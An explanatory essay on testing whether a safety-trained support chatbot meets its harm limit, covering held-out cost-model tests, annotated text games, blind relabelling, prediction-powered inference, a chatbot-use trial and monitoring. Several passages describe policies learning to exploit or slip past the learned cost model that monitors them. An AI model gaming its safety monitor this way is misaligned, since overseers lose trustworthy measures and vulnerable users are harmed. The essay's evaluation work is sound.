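A guarantee about a score is still useful. It replaces "we trained the app to be safe" with a claim that an auditor can retest, because it specifies a number, a failure probability and a set of prompts. And if a certified app later harms people, bad luck in the test is an unlikely explanation, so the clinic can look for the fault in the cost model, the prompts or the choice to use an average.

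The test could also replace the cost model's scores with better ones, such as clinicians' labels on the held-out replies. The proof requires only independent measurements with the right average, so it would still hold, and the bound would apply to violations as clinicians judge them.

The option to return no model may matter even more. Ordinary training always produces a chatbot, and a team that has paid for the training will be tempted to release it. HC-RLHF treats returning no model as a normal result, which is useful when the harm is serious and data are scarce. But its value depends on what the clinic does next. The paper suggests that a practitioner might go back to the base model, but the theorem counts returning no model as safe by definition, so it doesn't show that the base model is safe. A support app would need a better fallback, such as a nurse or an earlier version that has passed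 its own test.

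## Checking a learned cost against independent evidence

Testing a policy's safety by scoring its replies to new prompts with the same cost model used in training is circular. A policy that has met its limit on the learned cost will usually pass, because training moved it towards replies that this particular model scores low, whether or not they are harmless.

### A test that a harmful policy also passes

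Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that the support app commits violations in 2 per cent of its conversations and that it does so in 20 per cent. How much a test tells her depends on how often each version of the app would pass. With some made-up but plausible pass rates, Bayes' rule gives:

| Test | Safe app passes | Harmful app passes | Chance that an app that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
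| The cost model used in training | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| An AI judge with similar blind spots | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent reviewers | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The first test can show that a policy meets the limit only on its training prompts, and it is a fair way to compare how well two training methods enforce the same learned limit. It gives the designer no new evidence about whether the learned cost is accurate.

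Published evaluations often rely on the learned cost itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses one cost model for the training signal, the safety test and the failure rate on held-out prompts. That model classified 99 per cent of the replies from one HC-RLHF chatbot as safe. The reward model used in training also judged helpfulness. When both replies were classified as safe, it scored HC-RLHF's higher than Safe RLHF's in 70 per cent of cases for one language model and 92 per cent for another.

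The paper adds a judge from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is an improvement. On 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 6 per cent of the time. The judge's instructions also resembled those Safe RLHF's developers had written for their own evaluation, so the definition of harm was probably much the same.

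Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with Safe RLHF in a language-model experiment. The two methods' learned costs were almost identical (−3.03 and −2.97), but the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put PbCRL ahead by almost 6 percentage points. There was no true cost against which to check either result. A chatbot trained with no cost limit had an average learned cost of −0.57, so it too would have met a limit of zero.

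### Moral violations in text games

In a text game, software records every action, so people can write down in advance which actions are wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labeled actions this way in 25 Infocom adventure games, where a player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code and marking the morally significant actions. For each action, they recorded whether it was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1.

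The games often reward bad behaviour. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were annotated as immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the annotations for testing. Their moral signal came from a language model trained on a separate collection of everyday moral judgements. The model scored each action the program considered. If the score passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from its estimate of the action's value, which in effect banned the action. For comparison, they ran a version that used the annotations themselves as the signal.

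MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a larger collection of 134 text games with labels for thirteen kinds of ethical violation. One of these, "non-physical harm", includes emotional bullying and comes closest to an emotional violation. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate classifier for each of the ten most common kinds, using one set of games, and tested them on ten other games. They started with programs that had learned to earn points and mixed each program's choice of action with the classifier's:

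$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{points}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

With α = 0 the program only pursues points, and with α = 1 it only avoids whatever the classifier labels a violation. The table shows the results for α = 1.

| Measure | No moral signal | Learned signal | Annotations as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket: total severity of immoral actions per episode | 3.13 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
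| Jiminy Cricket: share of the game completed | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI: non-physical harm (random play = 100) | 184.8 | 59.2 | 16.0 |
| MACHIAVELLI: share of available points | 29.7% | 11.9% | 13.1% |

In Jiminy Cricket, the learned signal reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The figure in the paper's text is 64 per cent, but its own results give 39.) That reduction was about two-fifths as large as the one achieved with the annotations. More than half of the improvement came from two of the 25 games, and behaviour got worse in three games. The programs also completed less than 4 per cent of the available puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a competent player would behave under the same signal.

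In MACHIAVELLI, the learned signal achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction in non-physical harm, but the program then earned no more points than random play (12.0 per cent). With α = 0.5 it earned 15.6 per cent, with a harm score of 89.3. The results also vary a lot between games. For physical harm at α = 1, the paper reports a score of 62 in one place and 91 in another.

The classifier for non-physical harm was useful for choosing between actions but would have been a poor measure of how often violations occurred. It was 87 per cent accurate and caught 82 per cent of the harmful actions, but its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.208. These figures imply that about 2 per cent of the test actions were harmful, that the classifier flagged about 14 per cent, and that only one flag in eight was correct.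 Used as a cost with a limit of 5 per cent, it would have overstated the violation rate sevenfold. It could still steer the program because it only had to find the least harmful of the available actions, and a false alarm about one action does little damage if the others score better.

Reducing one kind of violation can also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, and vice versa. They suggest this happens because the games often offer a milder wrong as an alternative to a serious one. A designer who checked only the violation in the cost function would miss the increase in others.

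The standard was more independent in Jiminy Cricket than in MACHIAVELLI. In Jiminy Cricket, the moral signal and the annotations came from different data. MACHIAVELLI trained and evaluated its classifiers with the same annotation scheme, so good results show that the classifiers can apply the scheme to new games but don't show that the scheme is right.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose main characters are androids. Three of the researchers rated the options at 30 decisions as good, bad or irrelevant for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. Their agreement before discussion was very high (0.878 on a multi-rater kappa). In one scene, an android can get information about rebel androids by shooting another android. The researchers rated shooting as good for harmlessness, because the information would help protect humans, and refusing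 as bad. Anyone who thinks an android can be a victim would reverse these ratings. The researchers' agreement can't show which ratings are right, because they all applied the same rule.

The benchmark tests existing models and doesn't train any against a learned cost. Of the twelve models, which include GPT-4o and o3, nine made significantly different choices when they had the game's images, dialogue and history instead of a text-only version of the dilemma. A model that passes a written moral test may therefore behave differently in an app that gives it more context.

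Annotated games can show whether a learned signal changes behaviour and how far it falls short of a fixed standard. But the victims are fictional, so the games can't show whether a real user was hurt.

### Blind relabelling

For a support app, the closest equivalent to such annotations is a fresh set of human labels on the trained policy's own conversations. The design takes some care:

1. Draw conversations at random from the trained policy's actual use. Conversations that the cost model flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the violations it missed.
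2. Mix in conversations from the earlier policy and some known violations. Remove the scores and anything else that identifies the version.
3. Recruit reviewers who supplied none of the training labels and did not help to write the policy's guidelines. Two of them should judge each conversation separately.
4. Settle what counts as a violation, and how to resolve disagreements, before anyone sees the results.

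Reviewers may give the new, safer version the benefit of the doubt if they know they are reading it. The older conversations show whether the new policy is an improvement by the reviewers' standard, and the known violations show how many the reviewers miss.

Even finding no violations leaves some doubt, because the sample may have missed them by chance. If the true rate is p, the probability that n random conversations contain no violations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

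$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 conversations and no violations, the rate is therefore below about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only half of the violations, every bound doubles:

| Violations found in 3,000 conversations | Upper bound if reviewers miss none | Upper bound if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
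| 0 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.52% |

At five minutes each, reading 3,000 conversations once takes 250 hours. A designer who only wants to check that the violation rate is below 5 per cent needs far fewer. If 59 randomly chosen conversations contain no violations, the rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One clinician can read that many in about five hours, so it is hard to justify relying on the cost model alone.

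The conversations also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 come from 300 users, and the app harms a few users in every conversation and the rest in none. The reviewers have then checked only 300 independent cases, and the share of harmed users could be as high as 1 per cent.

A fresh panel can expose errors that the policy learned to exploit, but not errors that the panel shares with the original raters. For example, a panel using the guide that Safe RLHF's crowdworkers used would probably miss flattery too. Some of the panel could therefore work without the guide and mark any reply they think would be bad for the user. If these raters keep marking flattery and those using the guide never do, the guide needs to change.

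### Correcting many machine scores with a few human labels

A cost model can score millions of conversations, far more than the few thousand a panel can label. Prediction-powered inference uses the cost model to estimate the violation rate in the large sample, and uses the panel's labels on a small random sample to check how far off that estimate is.

Let $F_i$ be 1 if the cost model flags conversation i and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_j$ be 1 if the panel calls conversation j a violation. With N machine-scored conversations and n others that have both a score and a label, the estimate is

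$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-F_j\bigr)$$

Suppose the cost model flags 4.9 per cent of a million conversations, just inside a limit of 5 per cent. The panel reads another 2,000 at random and finds 120 violations, or 6 per cent. The model flagged 80 of these and 20 harmless conversations, a total of 100, or 5 per cent. Its rate was 1 percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate is 4.9 + 1.0 = 5.9 per cent, which is over the limit.

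The standard error depends mostly on how often the model and the panel disagree. Here they disagree about 60 of the 2,000 conversations:

| Method | Estimated rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model alone | 4.9% | Very narrow, but around the wrong value |
| Panel alone | 6.0% | 5.0% to 7.0% |
| Both combined | 5.9% | 5.1% to 6.7% |

The designer would pass the app if they relied only on the cost model. The panel's labels alone don't quite rule out that the app meets the limit, but combining them with the cost model shows that it doesn't. The designer would need nearly 3,800 labels to get an equally narrow interval from the panel alone.

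Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method works only if the labelled conversations are comparable to the others. A designer can ensure that they are by drawing both samples at random from the same policy's conversations. The estimate is then right on average however bad the cost model is, although a bad model makes it less precise.

That becomes important after long training, when the policy may have learned to avoid what the model detects. Suppose the model now flags only 10 of the panel's 120 violations and the same 20 harmless conversations. The combined estimate is then slightly less precise than the panel's count alone. PPI++, the refinement that Fiedler tested, avoids this by giving a poor model less weight. But no version can correct the panel's errors, because all of them treat the panel's labels as the truth.

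### What happens to users later

Some violations show up only in their later effects on people. To study these violations, researchers have to follow users over time, preferably after randomly assigning them to different versions of a chatbot.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at MIT and the other four at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot they tested. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

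Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress when separated from it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use). A designer might want the support app's cost to represent something close to these outcomes.

Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues point out. The trial therefore can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

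The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason. Participants used it for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, so the sample includes few people who rely on a chatbot for hours.

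The comparisons between conditions are stronger because the assignment was random. After adjusting for time spent, the two voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though these advantages faded with heavier use. But the adjustment weakens this evidence because the voice itself probably increased use. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. If longer use does harm, adjusting for it leaves out part of the harm that the voice causes.

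At the same level of chatbot use, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose any topic. A cost that penalised personal conversation would therefore look justified if the designer measured loneliness and harmful if she measured dependence. No analysis can remove this conflict, because it comes from the choice of which outcome to measure.

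The most useful result for a learned cost would be that a score computed from the conversations predicts how users fare later. The study used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in the conversations, but its main findings concern time spent, the assigned voice and topic, and the participants' own characteristics. For example, people who were more prone to attachment tended to end up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more tended to end up more dependent. Loneliness at the start also very strongly predicted loneliness at the end. These results don't establish that a score for the chatbot's replies can stand in for harm to the user.

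A designer could test that directly by assigning users at random to two versions of the support app, one trained with a strict cost limit and the other with a loose one. If the strict version has a much lower learned cost but its users do no better, either the cost doesn't measure what matters to them or the trial was too small. Size is a serious obstacle, because the trial would need about 3,800 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 10 per cent deteriorated in one group and 12 per cent in the other. Fang and colleagues had about 109 in each of their nine conditions, but their outcomes were scores on a scale, and detecting a difference in those takes fewer people than detecting one in rare events.

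Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any that developed in the first few days, and four weeks may be too short to detect dependence that develops slowly. A trial can show that one version of an app leaves people worse off than another, which no panel of readers can. But the results come months later, when the company may already have replaced the policy being tested, and they don't identify which messages caused the harm.

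### Review, rules and monitoring

For many kinds of violation, a designer will have no annotations, no panel she trusts and no trial. She can still rely less on the learned cost by having people review the cases where it is uncertain and by deciding the clearest cases without it.

The cost model is uncertain when its score is near the middle of the range, or when several models trained on different data disagree. A person should see these conversations first, but not only these, because a model can also be confidently wrong. Suppose the app has 100,000 conversations a week, the model is uncertain about 2,000 of them, and clinicians can read 1,000:

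| | Conversations | Read | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertain | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 600 |
| Model confident they are harmless | 98,000 | 200 | 1 | 490 |

Almost half of the estimated violations are in conversations that the model rated harmless, and that part of the estimate is based on a single violation among the 200 that clinicians read. Even if they had found none, the group could still have contained about 1,460 violations. The designer may want the clinicians to read fewer of the uncertain conversations and more of those rated harmless, even though they will then find fewer violations per hour.

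The app needs a safe default for when the model is uncertain, such as passing the conversation to a nurse, because reviewing conversations afterwards doesn't protect the user who is talking to the app now.

Fixed rules suit violations that are easy to recognise and that nobody would want to trade for engagement. For example, the app must never tell a user to stop taking prescribed medication, and when someone says they want to die, it must give a crisis contact and must not end the conversation. The designer can enforce these rules outside the policy, so training for reward can't weaken them, and anyone can test them with a list of prompts.

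Hendrycks and colleagues have some evidence on when a ban works better than a penalty. They compared their near-ban on immoral actions with a method that subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one:

| Source of the moral signal | Immorality with a near-ban | Immorality with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Learned model | 1.90 | 2.15 |

The ban was far more effective than the penalty when the signal was correct, but only slightly more effective when the signal came from a learned model. A larger penalty, or one that rises like λ, might have narrowed the gap when the signal was correct. Still, the result supports using bans where detection is nearly perfect. It also gives reason to expect little from a rule such as "never be manipulative", because the app would need a learned model to enforce it.

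Rules can be wrong too. The app that refused to discuss suicide and ended the conversation was following its operator's rule. Clinicians should therefore test each rule on real cases before it goes live, then review the conversations where it applied.

The error rates that the designer measured at launch will change as the policy, users and topics change. A small weekly review panel can detect these changes. Suppose reviewers normally find violations in 2 per cent of conversations and read 300 random ones a week, so they expect to find 6 violations. If the designer investigates whenever they find 11 or more, she will have a false alarm in about one week in 25. If the true rate doubles to 4 per cent, she has about a two-thirds chance of noticing in any one week and a 96 per cent chance within three weeks.

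A rise in the panel's count could also mean that the reviewers have become stricter. To check, the designer can mix the same 50 old conversations in with the new ones every few months. If the reviewers find more violations in the old conversations than they did before, their standard has become stricter, and the app may not have changed.
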